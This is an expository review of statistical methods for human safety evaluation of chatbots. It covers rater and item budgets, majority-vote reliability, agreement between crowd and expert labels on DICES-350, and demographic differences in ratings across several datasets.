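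The budget of 1,000 ratings applies to a perturbation of 0.3, which is a large difference between two models. For DICES-350, 500 ratings at K = 80 cover only six conversations, and for the last question about job tweets, 250 ratings at K = 240 cover a single tweet. These are too few items to justify releasing a chatbot. A team can also reasonably aim for something other than the lowest p-value. With the same 500 ratings for DICES-350, the confidence interval for total variation was narrowest at K = 7, which leaves about 70 conversations.

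### Keeping raters whole

Both of these studies draw every rating independently, as though a new person had judged each item. But one strict rater may judge hundreds of items and lower all their scores. In May 2026, Pandita and colleagues replaced the fitted distributions with real ratings and compared the three resampling schemes introduced earlier. For DICES-350, they kept each rater's ratings together across items. They also drew new raters for each item in DICES-350, D3code and the toxicity data. For the toxicity data, they also drew batches of comments rated by the same people.

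The program draws raters for G, then again for A and B on the same items, and randomly changes a fraction ε of B's ratings. Every draw is with replacement. Pandita and colleagues repeated this 1,000 times for each setting, with K up to 100 and budgets up to 50,000 ratings. For DICES-350, they used all 123 raters. The table gives the smallest budget that reached significance and the best K at that budget.

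| Metric | ε | Whole raters | New raters for each item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.3 | 5,000 (K = 40, p = 0.045) | 5,000 (K = 40, p = 0.019) |
| Mean absolute error | 0.3 | 1,000 (K = 100, p = 0.032) | 1,000 (K = 40, p = 0.020) |
| Accuracy | 0.2 | none | 25,000 (K = 20, p = 0.017) |
| Mean absolute error | 0.2 | 2,500 (K = 100, p = 0.039) | 1,000 (K = 80, p = 0.046) |

The mean absolute error compares the shares of each label, much as total variation does. At a perturbation of 0.3, 1,000 ratings were enough to reach significance with this metric, while accuracy required 5,000. At 0.2, accuracy never reached significance with whole raters, even with 50,000 ratings.

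For accuracy, the evidence looks stronger when a simulation ignores who gave each rating. At a perturbation of 0.3, the p-value was 0.019 when the simulation drew new raters for each item and 0.045 when it sampled whole raters. An evaluator who relied on the first figure would not realize that the test barely passed. The effect was larger in the toxicity data, where accuracy reached significance with 500 ratings when the simulation drew new raters for each item, but took 2,500 when it kept batches together.

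More items cannot fully make up for having few raters, because only more raters reduce the error caused by differences between raters. With whole raters and K = 1, one person supplies all the gold ratings, a second supplies model A's and a third supplies model B's. If the perturbation lowers B's agreement with the gold rater by seven points, and raters' agreement with that person varies with a standard deviation of seven points, B would look better than A about a quarter of the time, however many conversations the three people judged.

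### Why close votes favor more raters

*Forest vs Tree* found K = 1 best for accuracy on DICES-350, whereas K = 40 was best in the resampled ratings at a perturbation of 0.3. The schemes differ in whether they keep each rater's ratings together, but that can't be the full explanation, because K = 40 was also best with new raters for each item. Neither paper explains the discrepancy, but a likely reason is how evenly the DICES raters are split.

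In this simulation, an evaluator has 900 ratings, each from a different person, and two possible labels. Model A gives each label as often as the pool does. Model B does the same, except that a coin flip replaces 30% of its responses. The table shows how often A scores higher on accuracy, with ties split equally.

| Pool's split on every item | 900 items, K = 1 | 100 items, K = 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 90/10 | over 99.9% | 96% |
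| 80/20 | 99.6% | 98% |
| 70/30 | 86% | 93% |
| 60/40 | 60% | 68% |

When the pool is split 90/10, nine votes nearly always produce the majority label for both models. The gap between their accuracies shrinks from 9.6 points to 2.8, and the evaluator has 800 fewer items. With single ratings on 60/40 items, A matches the gold rating 52% of the time and B 51.4%. Nine votes widen this gap from 0.6 points to 3.1, roughly five times as much, while having a ninth of the items makes the scores only about three times as noisy. The extra votes are therefore worth the loss of items.

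The 58% agreement between DICES-350 raters corresponds to a typical split of around 70/30, which is in the part of the table where more raters help. Pandita and colleagues report gaps consistent with this. With new raters for each item and a perturbation of 0.2, the models were 1.4 points apart in recall, a measure closely related to accuracy, with one rating per item, and 5.7 points apart in accuracy with 20. In *Forest vs Tree*, single ratings already separated the models by 5.5 points at a perturbation of 0.3, so there was less to gain from voting. The fitted distribution may make the DICES conversations look clearer than they are, but the two studies also damage model B in different ways.

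Preferring more items is therefore a good rule for majority-vote accuracy when most items have a clear majority, which is more likely in ordinary chatbot traffic than in DICES.

### The case for one label per item

Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Don't Label Twice*, study how to find the more accurate of two classifiers that sort items into two categories, such as filters that flag unsafe replies. They prove that an evaluator with a large fixed budget should collect one label per item and label as many items as possible. This result seems to contradict any advice to collect more ratings per item.

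If a label is correct with probability q, and one classifier is more accurate than the other by a margin ε, the better one gains an average lead per item of

lead = (2q − 1) × ε

With q = 0.6 and a margin of five points, the lead is one point. A majority vote of three raises q to 0.648 and the lead to 1.48 points, but it also cuts the number of items to a third, which makes the result about 1.73 times as noisy (the square root of three). The noise therefore grows more than the lead. Three votes can never increase the lead by more than half, and Dorner and Hardt show that for any number of votes m, the lead grows by a factor of less than the square root of m.

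That comparison isn't conclusive, because its bounds might be looser for one strategy than for the other. The full proof uses Cramér's theorem, which gives the exact rate at which the chance of picking the wrong classifier falls as the test set grows. The proof covers only sufficiently large budgets. Dorner and Hardt conjecture that the result holds for all budgets, and they found no real exception among almost five billion combinations of settings.

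The result depends on several assumptions.

- There are two labels and one of them is correct. Dorner and Hardt take the correct label to be the one most of the crowd would choose, so a random rater is right more than half the time.
- Each label comes from an independently chosen rater. One label per item is a poor plan if the same person supplies all of them.
- Finding another item costs almost nothing.
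- Label errors don't systematically favor the worse classifier. They could if it had been trained on part of the test set and had learned the raters' mistakes.
- Voting doesn't improve the labels much more on the items that the better classifier gets right than on those it gets wrong.

The cost of items may matter most in safety work, where people have to write or search for conversations that provoke a chatbot. If getting one conversation costs as much as four ratings, a budget worth 1,000 ratings buys 200 conversations rated once or about 143 rated three times. Rating each conversation three times then makes the result only 1.18 times as noisy and, in the example above, multiplies the lead by 1.48, so it is the better choice.

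Dorner and Hardt also make an exception for evaluators who need a precise estimate of one classifier's accuracy rather than a ranking. They leave open whether the result extends to three or more labels. Asking two raters and adding a third only when the two disagree might also make repeated labels competitive. They still recommend collecting several ratings on a small initial sample to find ambiguous instructions before labeling at scale.

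Dorner and Hardt's theorem is compatible with the finding that DICES favors K = 40, because the theorem assumes that each classifier gives one fixed answer per item, so voting improves only the test labels. In the simulators, K also sets how many responses each model gives, so voting makes both the gold label and the models' labels more stable. On closely divided items, the gap between the models can then grow faster than the square root of K. The theorem's setup fits a comparison of two filters with fixed outputs, while the simulators' setup is closer to a comparison of models whose answers vary from run to run.

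### Fitted distributions and resampled ratings

A parametric simulator, which is based on fitted distributions, can produce as many items and raters as needed, so researchers can examine designs that would be too expensive to run. But the accuracy of its results depends on its assumptions about how people disagree. Homan and colleagues chose the families of distributions by comparing histograms by eye. They assumed a form of normal distribution because most of their datasets have only three to six ratings per item, too few to show how opinion on any one item is distributed. Their results at K = 100 depend on that assumption.

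Resampling real ratings avoids it and can preserve each rater's habits, but it can't add opinions that are missing from the data. DICES-350 has 43,050 ratings before low-quality raters are removed, so a simulated budget of 50,000 has to reuse some. With K = 1, that budget would include each of the 350 conversations about 143 times, so the simulation can't show what would happen with thousands of different conversations.

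The problem is worse when each item has few ratings. If 70% of people would call a comment acceptable, five raters will all agree about it 17% of the time. Resampling those five ratings a hundred times then gives the same answer every time. Pandita and colleagues tested this by cutting DICES-350 down to five raters, and its p-values began to resemble those of the toxicity data, which has five ratings per comment. They suggest that the small number of raters may be responsible. The low values of K that worked best for toxicity may therefore reflect how the data were collected as much as they reflect toxic comments themselves.

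Every simulator described here also compares an ideal model with a randomly damaged copy. In a real comparison, the two models make different kinds of mistakes, and neither imitates human raters perfectly. The studies also define the perturbation differently, as a shift on a rating scale (Homan and colleagues), a mixing weight (*Forest vs Tree*), or a share of changed ratings (the resampling study). An evaluator can't easily translate "our new chatbot is slightly safer" into any of these measures.

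The simulations are most useful for comparing designs, such as whether a metric gains more from extra items or extra raters. The absolute budgets they predict are less certain because nobody has yet tested them on newly collected data. *Forest vs Tree* says such a test would require collecting several datasets with more ratings than necessary, which its researchers could not afford. *Toward a Human-Centered and Perspective-Aware Framework for Reproducible ML Evaluation* (Pandita and Homan, 2026), a thesis proposal from July, lists collecting data to check the predicted values of N and K as future work.

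## Majority labels checked against second panels and expert labels

All the simulations so far draw their teams from existing ratings. A harder test compares a label with new people's ratings or experts' judgment.

### Collecting the same ratings again

In *k-Rater Reliability* (2022), Wong and Paritosh ran this test on WordSim-353, a set of 353 word pairs that researchers use to check how well software measures similarity of meaning. Thirteen people originally scored each pair's similarity, and studies that use the dataset rely only on each pair's average score. Wong and Paritosh used the original instructions to collect two new sets of 13 scores per pair on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks.

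They define k-rater reliability as the chance-corrected agreement between two replications of a combined label, each based on k raters. The calculation is the same as for two individual raters, with combined labels in place of individual ratings. They drew k scores per pair from each new set, averaged them, and calculated Krippendorff's alpha between the two lists of averages. Alpha was 0.574 for single raters and 0.940 for averages of 13.

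Anyone who uses the averages needs the second figure. A reader who saw only the single-rater figure of 0.574 might reject the dataset as unreliable, although a new panel would reproduce its scores almost exactly. The single-rater figure is still useful because it describes the labeling process, including problems such as vague instructions that averaging over a large panel can conceal. Wong and Paritosh therefore recommend reporting both.

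They also estimated the 13-rater figure without a second panel.

| Method | Ratings used | Reliability of a 13-rater average |
|---|---|---|
| Replication | both new panels | 0.940 |
| Bootstrap | one new panel | 0.943 |
| Bootstrap | original panel | 0.953 |
| Intraclass correlation | original panel | 0.950 |

The bootstrap redrew 13 scores with replacement for each word pair and treated the redrawn sets as replications. The match between 0.943 and 0.940 is good evidence that one panel's ratings can predict how well a second panel will agree with it. The evidence applies to averages of 13 scores and two panels from the same marketplace.

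This kind of bootstrap makes small panels look too reliable. Every redrawn set shares the original panel's sampling error, so the calculation counts that error as agreement. For 13 raters with a single-rater reliability of 0.574, it overstates reliability by less than 0.01. For three raters with a single-rater reliability of 0.20, as in DICES-350, the bootstrap would give about 0.72, while the Spearman–Brown formula gives 0.43. Wong and Paritosh note that the bootstrap usually works best with 20 or more observations.

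Their definition also covers majority votes, since an evaluator can calculate kappa between two panels' majority labels. But they know of no formula that predicts this kappa from the agreement between single raters, and they list finding one as an open problem. This kappa can be much lower than the figure for averages, as in the earlier example of a set with easy and close items.

### Repeated panels on other tasks

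*Collect, Measure, Repeat* (Inel, Draws and Aroyo, 2023) compared repeated panels on nine datasets. In five of them, 15 raters picked the concepts relevant to a news video, and the researchers repeated each task twice, at least three months apart. Individual raters agreed little, with alphas between 0.25 and 0.44, but the share of raters who picked each concept had a rank correlation of at least 0.85 from one round to the next.

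The Spearman–Brown formula predicts the measured correlations well. When the concepts were organizations, alpha averaged 0.28, which implies a reliability of 0.86 for 15 raters, and the correlations were 0.85 to 0.87. People could take part in more than one round, which may have raised the correlations a little.

The results for majority votes are less informative. In five weekly rounds, at least 68 new raters sorted the same 20 product reviews into three categories. Agreement among raters (alpha) ranged from 0.20 to 0.41, and the majority labels from any two rounds were statistically associated. But an association doesn't show how many labels changed between rounds, and 20 reviews are too few to estimate a small rate of change.

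Inel and colleagues also put the optimal number of raters for these reviews at around 90, the number at which alpha barely varies between random subsets of raters. As with the software statements Herrmann and colleagues studied, it can take far more raters to get a stable agreement statistic than a stable label.

Panels from different populations may agree less. *Cross-replication Reliability* (2021) had people in Budapest, Kuala Lumpur and Mexico City label the emotions in the same short videos of faces. It measures agreement between two pools with xRR, which compares each rater in one pool with each rater in the other and corrects for chance as kappa does. If the pools are interchangeable, xRR equals the agreement within each pool, and for the news videos the two were roughly equal.

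Inel and colleagues found that emotion scores for the faces correlated poorly between the cities, which they attribute to differences in how people interpret emotions. Noise must also play a part, because only two people in each pool labeled each video. If one rater's reliability is 0.25, the average scores from two separate pairs of raters correlate at only 0.40, even within one city.

### Two pools of raters on 990 chatbot conversations

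The closest equivalent for safety ratings is *The Reasonable Effectiveness of Diverse Evaluation Data*, which recruited 96 people in India and the United States from two rating platforms. It collected 40 sets of ratings for each of 990 conversations, with 24 safety questions per conversation. Four months later it repeated the exercise with a second panel of 96 people, 19 of whom had been on the first.

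This design could show directly how often a majority label changes between platforms or between rounds, but the paper doesn't report either rate. About a quarter of its conversations had nearly equal numbers of "safe" and "unsafe" votes, with 15 to 25 on each side.

If the pool splits 60/40 on a conversation, two panels of 40 choose different labels 18% of the time, and if it splits 50/50, half the time. If the quarter of labels with close votes lies between those two cases and the other labels never change, a second panel of 40 would reverse roughly 5% to 13% of all labels. This estimate covers only chance differences between panels drawn from the same population, and any real difference between the pools would add to it.

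The paper measures the distance between two raters' answers to look for systematic differences. The published distances imply that a typical pair disagreed on about 1.7 of the 24 questions per conversation.

| Group | Questions on which two members disagree |
|---|---|
| United States | 1.1 |
| India | 2.3 |
| Women | 1.3 |
| Men | 2.1 |
| Platform 1 | 1.1 |
| Platform 2 | 2.3 |

The differences by country and gender were statistically significant, but the difference between platforms was not. The second platform supplied only 24 of the 96 raters in the round the paper analyzes, so the analysis could easily have missed a real difference. The table shows only how much the members of each group agreed with one another, and one group can be more divided than another and still produce the same majority labels.

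Some of the change between rounds would come from individuals changing their answers. Of the 19 people who took part twice, 11 contradicted their earlier answers at least ten times. One did so 3,199 times, which is 13% of that person's answers if they rated every conversation in both rounds, and a larger share if they rated fewer.

Small panels also exaggerate how many conversations are close. According to AIhub's *#NeurIPS2023 invited talk* (2024), a report on a lecture by Lora Aroyo, about 20% of the DICES-350 conversations had no clear consensus among all 123 raters. With 20 to 50 raters the share was 23% to 35%, and with fewer than 20 it was around 40% or more. Chance alone produces this pattern. If a pool splits 70/30, a panel of five drawn from it still splits 3–2 one way or the other 44% of the time. An evaluator who sees a 3–2 vote can't tell whether the item is contested or the panel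 was unusual.

### Expert labels in DICES-350

A second panel can confirm that a label is repeatable but not that it is correct. The gold labels in DICES-350 come from Google's in-house trust and safety experts, who write guidelines for raters and oversee safety evaluations. According to Aroyo and colleagues, one expert labeled each conversation and a group of five then verified the label.

Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2023), in *All that Agrees Is Not Gold*, compared these labels with the majority vote of the 104 crowd raters. The counts below are calculated from the paper's percentages.

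| | Experts: safe | Experts: unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd majority: safe | 161 (46%) | 105 (30%) |
| Crowd majority: unsafe | 14 (4%) | 70 (20%) |

Most of the 34% mismatch comes from conversations that the experts call unsafe and the crowd majority calls safe. The crowd majority agrees with the experts on 92% of the conversations the experts call safe, but on only 40% of those the experts call unsafe. If the expert labels are right, a company that relied on this crowd would miss three out of five unsafe replies. When the crowd majority does call a reply unsafe, the experts agree 83% of the time. Overall agreement of 66% corresponds to a kappa of 0.32, because a crowd that called everything safe would have agreed with the experts on half the conversations.

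Larger teams agree with the experts slightly more often overall. The xRR between individual crowd raters and the experts' gold labels is 0.20, which implies that a single rater matches the experts about 58% of the time. This rate approaches 66% for large teams.

On the 119 conversations where the majority of raters disagrees with the experts, larger teams are less likely to match the experts. In one of them, the user asks why Asian people are "so scrawny". The chatbot replies that it may not be the best one to ask, and asks why the user wants to know. The experts called this reply unsafe because of bias about inherited attributes, but 70 of the 104 raters called it safe. Even if the other 34 all called it unsafe, a random team's majority vote would match the experts at these rates.

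| Team size | Match with pool majority | Match with experts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 33% |
| 3 | 75% | 25% |
| 9 | 86% | 14% |
| 25 | 96% | 4% |

An evaluator who measured only consensus reliability would see the label improving.

The gap also depends on why raters call a reply unsafe. Wang and colleagues calculated xRR between the crowd and the experts for each group of safety questions.

| Reason | xRR |
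|---|---|
| Political affiliation | 0.40 |
| Harmful content | 0.31 |
| Unfair bias | 0.24 |
| Misinformation | 0.22 |
| Policy violations | 0.13 |

The crowd and the experts reported policy violations about equally often, but mostly in different conversations. Experts were more likely than the crowd to cite bias about inherited attributes (24.6% vs. 11.6%) and bias about gender or sexual orientation (11.5% vs. 2.8%). The crowd was more likely to cite harmful advice or a chatbot that tolerated abuse from the user.

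### How many lay raters equal one journalist

An evaluator can't judge whether 66% is a poor result without knowing how often a second expert would have matched the gold label. DICES-350 has only one gold label per conversation, so evaluators can't measure this with it. In a study of misinformation, several experts rated every item independently, which makes the comparison possible.

In *Searching For or Reviewing Evidence Improves Crowdworkers' Misinformation Judgments* (2021), Resnick, Alfayez and colleagues had four journalists and a large crowd rate 368 news articles on a seven-point scale from "not misleading at all" to "false or extremely misleading". Each article received 54 crowd ratings in each of three conditions. In the first, raters only opened the article. In the second, they also had to search for evidence and submit a link to the best they found. In the third, they reviewed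 links that raters in the second condition had submitted.

The researchers then drew an equivalence curve for each condition.

1. Pick k crowd ratings at random for each article and average them.
2. Correlate the averages with the ratings of one journalist.
3. Repeat with many random draws and with each of the four journalists, and plot the mean correlation against k.
4. Correlate each journalist's ratings with another's, and draw the mean correlation as a horizontal line. Do the same for averages of two and three journalists.
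5. Find the value of k at which the curve crosses each line.

*Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (2021) formally defines the crossing point as the smallest panel whose expected score is at least as high as the score it is compared with, and uses it to express an AI classifier's accuracy as a number of human raters. The number can be fractional, so 7.69 means eight raters on 69% of the items and seven on the rest.

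One journalist's ratings had an average correlation of 0.65 with another's. For averages of two and three journalists, the figures were 0.70 and 0.73.

| | Article only | Own search | Shared links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of one lay rater with a journalist | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Single-rater reliability within the crowd | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| Lay raters equal to one journalist | 7.69 | 3.40 | 3.80 |
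| Lay raters equal to two journalists | over 54 | 7.08 | 13.55 |
| Lay raters equal to three journalists | over 54 | 15.22 | over 54 |

Crowds can therefore replace experts on this task, at least if each rater looks for evidence. The figure of 15.22 is less certain than it looks, because the curve is almost flat there. When Resnick and colleagues resampled the articles, 18 raters who had searched for evidence themselves beat three journalists in only 66% of the samples, and 54 raters did so in 97%.

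The curves flatten because averaging removes only part of the difference between a lay rater and a journalist. Resnick and colleagues describe a rating as the sum of three parts:

rating = truth + group offset + rater noise

The group offset is the distance between the truth and the average opinion of everyone in that group. Averaging k raters divides the variance of the noise by k but leaves the offset unchanged. If c is one lay rater's correlation with a journalist and r is the reliability of a single lay rater, the correlation for an average of k raters is

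c × √(k / (1 + (k − 1) × r))

which approaches c / √r as k grows. The table gives limits of about 0.71 for raters who only opened the article, 0.77 for those who searched and 0.73 for those who saw shared links. The first limit is below the score of three journalists and the third is almost equal to it, which explains why even 54 raters fell short.

The third condition also shows that higher reliability can come with lower validity. Raters who reviewed the same links agreed with one another more than those who searched for themselves, but large groups of them were worse at predicting a journalist's rating. Resnick and colleagues suggest that the shared links led raters to make the same mistakes.

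The formula gives a much lower limit for DICES-350. With 0.20 for both c and r, the share of raters who say "unsafe" could never correlate with the gold label at more than about 0.45. Ten raters would already reach 0.38 and all 104 would reach 0.44. (The majority label, which ignores the size of the majority, correlates with the gold label at 0.37.)

This limit assumes that the gold labels are perfectly repeatable. Unofficial Google Data Science explains how to correct for noise in both sets of labels by dividing xRR by the square root of each group's reliability. If gold labels from a second team of experts agreed with the first only as well as two crowd raters agree with each other, the corrected figure would be 1, and the crowd and the experts would be measuring the same thing. Six people were involved in each gold label, so its reliability is probably higher than that. But the five verifiers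 were checking an existing label, which is weaker evidence of repeatability than five independent ratings would be.

### Crowd error or a different standard

If the experts are right, the 34% mismatch is mostly the crowd's error. Trust and safety staff know the company's policy, including rules that the rating form only summarizes. In one DICES conversation, the chatbot cheerfully goes along with a user's plans to set off fireworks on the Fourth of July. The experts called this unsafe because fireworks are regulated goods. A rater who didn't know that the policy covered fireworks would have had little reason to call the conversation unsafe.

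Crowd majorities may also differ from expert labels because the crowd applies a different standard, which may be just as legitimate. Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Case for Moving Beyond “Gold Data” in AI Safety Evaluation* that experts know how to turn a company's legal and policy requirements into model behavior. Crowd raters know more about how people in their own communities experience harm. Firework laws differ from state to state, so many raters may have seen nothing wrong with a legal family celebration.

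The direction of the mismatch is some evidence against part of this argument. If lived experience helped the crowd notice harms that experts overlook, the crowd alone should have called many conversations unsafe, but it did so in just 4% of all conversations. In another 30%, the experts saw a harm, often bias, that most of the crowd did not. The majority vote may hide some of the crowd's knowledge, since raters who recognize a harm can be outvoted. Raters may also have noticed a stereotype but judged the chatbot's reply to it acceptable.

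The misreading that Oesterling and colleagues found doesn't explain the 30% either, because judging the user's words makes raters stricter than the experts. It could account for some of the 4%, but the 30% would have to come from another error, such as unfamiliarity with the policy or a failure to notice what a reply implies.

Wang and colleagues tried to separate noise from systematic disagreement by measuring how much the share of "unsafe" ratings varied within a topic. The share varied relatively little for conversations about gender and sexism, where xRR was only 0.08. They conclude that the crowd was consistent and that the mismatch was not due to ambiguity or random noise. The share varied widely for conversations containing personal insults, which they interpret as a sign of ambiguity.

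Their conclusion about gender and sexism is plausible, but the test doesn't separate the two causes well. With 104 raters, chance moves the share for a conversation by only about five percentage points. A wide spread therefore mostly shows that the crowd found some conversations much worse than others, and its ranking could still differ systematically from the experts'. The test also can't show whether the crowd or the experts are right, and the misinformation study has the same problem. Among people who only opened the article, between three and four liberals together predicted a journalist's rating as well as another journalist did, but 18 conservatives did not. Resnick and colleagues point out that the liberals may have been better informed, or the journalists may have shared the liberals' leanings.

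An experiment could better separate the explanations by randomly assigning people to judge the same replies with or without the full policy that the experts used. If the raters who see the policy agree more with the gold labels, especially on regulated goods and policy violations, the original crowd lacked information. If they can explain the rule correctly and still call the replies safe, they probably disagree with how the experts apply it. Asking them separately whether a reply breaks the policy and whether it is harmful would show whether they accept the rule itself.

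The misinformation study comes close to this design, since it assigned people to its conditions at random. Searching for evidence brought the crowd's judgments closer to the journalists', but part of the improvement may have come from selection. The searchers who remained may have been more careful people, because only 28% of those assigned to search completed and passed the qualification task, against 41% of those who only had to read.

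*BabelSafe* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, showed ordinary raters the relevant safety rule and asked whether each text broke it. On average, individual raters matched the benchmark's labels 81.6% of the time. They matched 88.1% of the time on simple user requests and 82.8% on two kinds of harder request, which implies about 73% on AI responses if the four types count equally. The AI responses were deliberately close to the policy's boundaries. The 73% estimate is well above the 58% for a single rater in DICES-350, but the items are different and a language model produced BabelSafe's labels. The study doesn't show how much seeing the rule helped, because that would require a second group to judge the same responses without it.

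## How the make-up of a team changes its majority vote

Suppose 80% of group A and 30% of group B would call a chatbot's reply unsafe, and each group makes up half of the population. A team of nine from group A votes "unsafe" 98% of the time, and a team of nine from group B votes "safe" 90% of the time. If an evaluator checks the label with a second team from the same group, the two teams agree 96% of the time in A and 82% of the time in B, so the label looks reliable. But a team from A and a team from B agree only 11% of the time.

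In one conversation, 70% of the Black raters and 36% of the White raters called a chatbot's reply about the "lynching tree" unsafe. If "unsure" counts as safe, a team of nine drawn at random from a large group that splits like the Black raters would vote "unsafe" 90% of the time, and a team from a group that splits like the White raters would vote "safe" 81% of the time. Homan and colleagues chose this conversation as an illustration, and most gaps between groups are much smaller.

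### What a quota does to the vote

In the 2025 simulation, more diverse teams were more reliable, but they also tended to be larger. Probability theory shows how a quota affects reliability when team size stays the same.

In a team of nine drawn at random from the whole population, the number of "unsafe" votes varies because people within each group disagree and because the number of members from each group differs from team to team. In the example, 18% of random teams have at least seven members from one group. A quota removes the second source of variation.

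Let p be the share of the population that would say "unsafe", p(g) the share within group g, and w(g) that group's share of the population. For a team of n people, the variance of the number of "unsafe" votes is

random team: n × p × (1 − p)

quota team: n × Σ w(g) × p(g) × (1 − p(g))

The difference between them is n × Σ w(g) × (p(g) − p)², which is the variation between groups. Here p is 0.55, so the random team's variance is 9 × 0.55 × 0.45 = 2.23. The quota team's variance is 9 × (½ × 0.16 + ½ × 0.21) = 1.67. (Nine seats don't divide evenly, so this is the average for teams with five members from A and teams with five from B.)

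Both kinds of team average 4.95 "unsafe" votes, slightly more than half of nine. The quota team's count stays closer to that average, so it falls below half less often.

| Team | Votes "unsafe" |
|---|---|
| Nine from A | 98% |
| Five from A, four from B | 71% |
| Five from each, coin flip for ties | 64% |
| Nine at random | 62% |
| Four from A, five from B | 56% |
| Nine from B | 10% |

The pool majority is "unsafe", so the quota raises the match rate from 62% to 64%. This gain is small given that the two groups differ by 50 percentage points. In a team of nine, it matters much more which group gets the odd seat.

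In very small teams, a quota can lower the match rate. Suppose three equal groups call a reply unsafe 100%, 30% and 30% of the time, or 53% overall. A team with one member from each group votes "unsafe" 51% of the time, compared with 55% for three randomly chosen people. With 15 raters, five from each group, the quota team again votes "unsafe" more often than a random team, 62% of the time compared with 60%.

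The quota also has to match the groups' shares of the population. If group A makes up a fifth of the population, 60% of people call the reply safe. Nine random raters agree with that majority 73% of the time, and a team of ten with two members from A agrees with it 75% of the time. A team with five members from each group contradicts it 64% of the time by voting "unsafe". Equal quotas are useful for comparing groups, but the majority vote of a team chosen this way estimates the opinion of a population in which all groups are the same size.

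### Differences between groups in the DICES ratings

*GRASP* divides the agreement within each group of DICES-350 raters (Krippendorff's alpha) by the group's agreement with everyone else (xRR). A ratio above 1 means that members agree with one another more than with outsiders.

| Group | Raters | Within group | With others | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latine | 22 | 0.215 | 0.189 | 1.14 |
| Black | 23 | 0.193 | 0.181 | 1.06 |
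| Multiracial | 13 | 0.153 | 0.168 | 0.92 |
| White | 25 | 0.145 | 0.159 | 0.91 |
| Asian | 21 | 0.145 | 0.166 | 0.87 |
| White men | 9 | 0.218 | 0.173 | 1.26 |
| Latine women | 12 | 0.238 | 0.199 | 1.20 |
| White women | 16 | 0.114 | 0.152 | 0.75 |
| Asian women | 9 | 0.073 | 0.134 | 0.54 |

The researchers tested whether chance could explain these ratios by shuffling the demographic profiles among the raters many times and recalculating the ratios. After they corrected for the number of comparisons, only the ratio for White men, a group of nine raters, remained significant. Neither age nor gender alone showed a significant pattern.

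Asian women agreed with other raters more than with one another. A team of only Asian women would therefore not represent a shared viewpoint, and a second such team would be less likely to reach the same majority vote than one would expect from two teams with the same make-up.

Which group agrees most also depends on the measure. Aroyo and colleagues found that Latine raters agreed most by alpha, but White raters agreed most by the share of a group that chose its most popular label. White raters said "safe" more often, which raises raw agreement but not alpha. If Latine raters call a third of conversations unsafe, two Latine raters would agree with each other on about 65% of conversations, and so would two White raters, despite the gap in alpha. The share choosing the most popular label is a better measure of how repeatable a group's majority vote is.

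### Image ratings from 30 demographic groups

Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose View of Safety?*, collected a larger set of safety ratings, called DIVE, for 1,000 AI-generated images, each shown with the user's prompt. The 637 raters came from 30 groups of similar size, one for each combination of two genders, three age bands and five ethnic groups. Each person rated about 50 images from "not at all harmful" to "completely harmful". In selecting images, the researchers favored those that had divided an earlier panel trained in safety policy, so disagreement was likely. Overall alpha was 0.24.

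The difference between two groups is expressed as the probability that a member of one gives a higher score than a member of the other, where 0.5 means no difference.

| Comparison | Harm to the rater | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| Black raters above White raters | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Women above men | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Gen Z above Gen X | 0.503 | 0.502 |

These gaps are small, and they narrow when raters judge how others would see the image. An evaluator can therefore change how much a team's make-up matters by changing the question raters are asked.

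The group patterns in DIVE differ from those in DICES, so an evaluator can't assume that a group that stood out on one task will stand out on the next. White men had a ratio of 1.02 in DIVE, which is close to no pattern. White women were more cohesive than expected (1.14), although in DICES they were less so. Black Gen Z and Black Millennial raters had the highest ratios, at about 1.4 and 1.3.

Rastogi and colleagues also simulated teams. For each image, they drew five ratings from one group and five from everyone else, averaged each set, and used a threshold to label the image safe or unsafe. They repeated this 100 times and counted the images on which the two labels differed in the same direction in at least half of the repetitions. Of the 450 images in the bias category, South Asian, Latinx and Black teams each flagged 24 to 28 (5% to 6%) that the other raters passed. In each category,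 women flagged 9 to 14 images that men passed.

If two large groups held the same opinions, their teams would differ in a given direction at most a quarter of the time, so requiring them to differ that way half the time is a demanding standard. But each image has only about 32 ratings, about six from each ethnic group, so drawing five of those six 100 times gives nearly the same team every time. The differences on some of the 24 to 28 images may therefore come from a few unusually strict people. Running the simulation on randomly formed groups of the same size would show how many images are affected.

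Groups can also use the rating scale differently. *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* tests this on the same images by calculating, for each score a group gave, the share of images that reference raters labelled unsafe. If higher scores mean worse violations, that share should rise with the score. It rose least steadily for Latinx and East Asian groups when the policy-trained raters were the reference, and for Black groups when the rest of the crowd was the reference.

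Black raters' scores therefore matched the crowd's judgment poorly but matched the experts' judgment better. The researchers suggest that the policy may cover harms to marginalized groups that the crowd overlooks. They warn against using their measures to exclude groups. The same caution applies to quality checks, because the DICES team used unusually frequent disagreement with others as one sign that a rater should be inspected for possible removal.

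### Raters from eight world regions

For *D3CODE* (2024), Davani, Díaz and colleagues asked 4,309 people in 21 countries how offensive they found English social media comments. At least three people in each of eight regions rated each comment. The ratio of agreement within a region to agreement with other regions was 1.36 for Sub-Saharan Africa, 1.31 for North America and 1.22 for Western Europe, but 1.00 for the group of countries around China.

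The regions' majority labels sometimes contradicted one another. For example, most raters from North America, Latin America, Oceania and the Arab countries found a comment about transgender athletes offensive, while most raters from Western Europe, Sub-Saharan Africa, and the Indian and Chinese regions did not.

With so few raters per region, chance alone could produce many such splits. If every rater in every region had a 50% chance of calling a comment offensive, eight regional majorities would still split four against four 27% of the time. The dataset has more than 4,500 comments, many chosen because earlier raters had disagreed. The agreement ratios pool many comments, so they are better evidence of regional differences than any single example.

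Davani and colleagues also grouped the raters by their answers to a questionnaire about moral values such as loyalty, purity and equality. One of the six resulting groups had a ratio of 1.46, higher than that of any region, but another had a ratio of 0.75, and three had ratios between 0.97 and 1.04. Grouping raters by values produced one cohesive group in this data, but overall it did not sort them better than grouping by region.

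### How much demographics explain

The gain from a quota depends on how much of the disagreement about an item lies between groups. In the opening example, that share is 25%. *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) estimated this share in three real datasets. No single demographic trait explained more than 1.7% of the variation in DICES, 2.6% in POPQUORN (ratings of Reddit comments) or 6.2% in D3CODE. Two raters from the same group agreed at most 3.1 percentage points more often than two from different groups.

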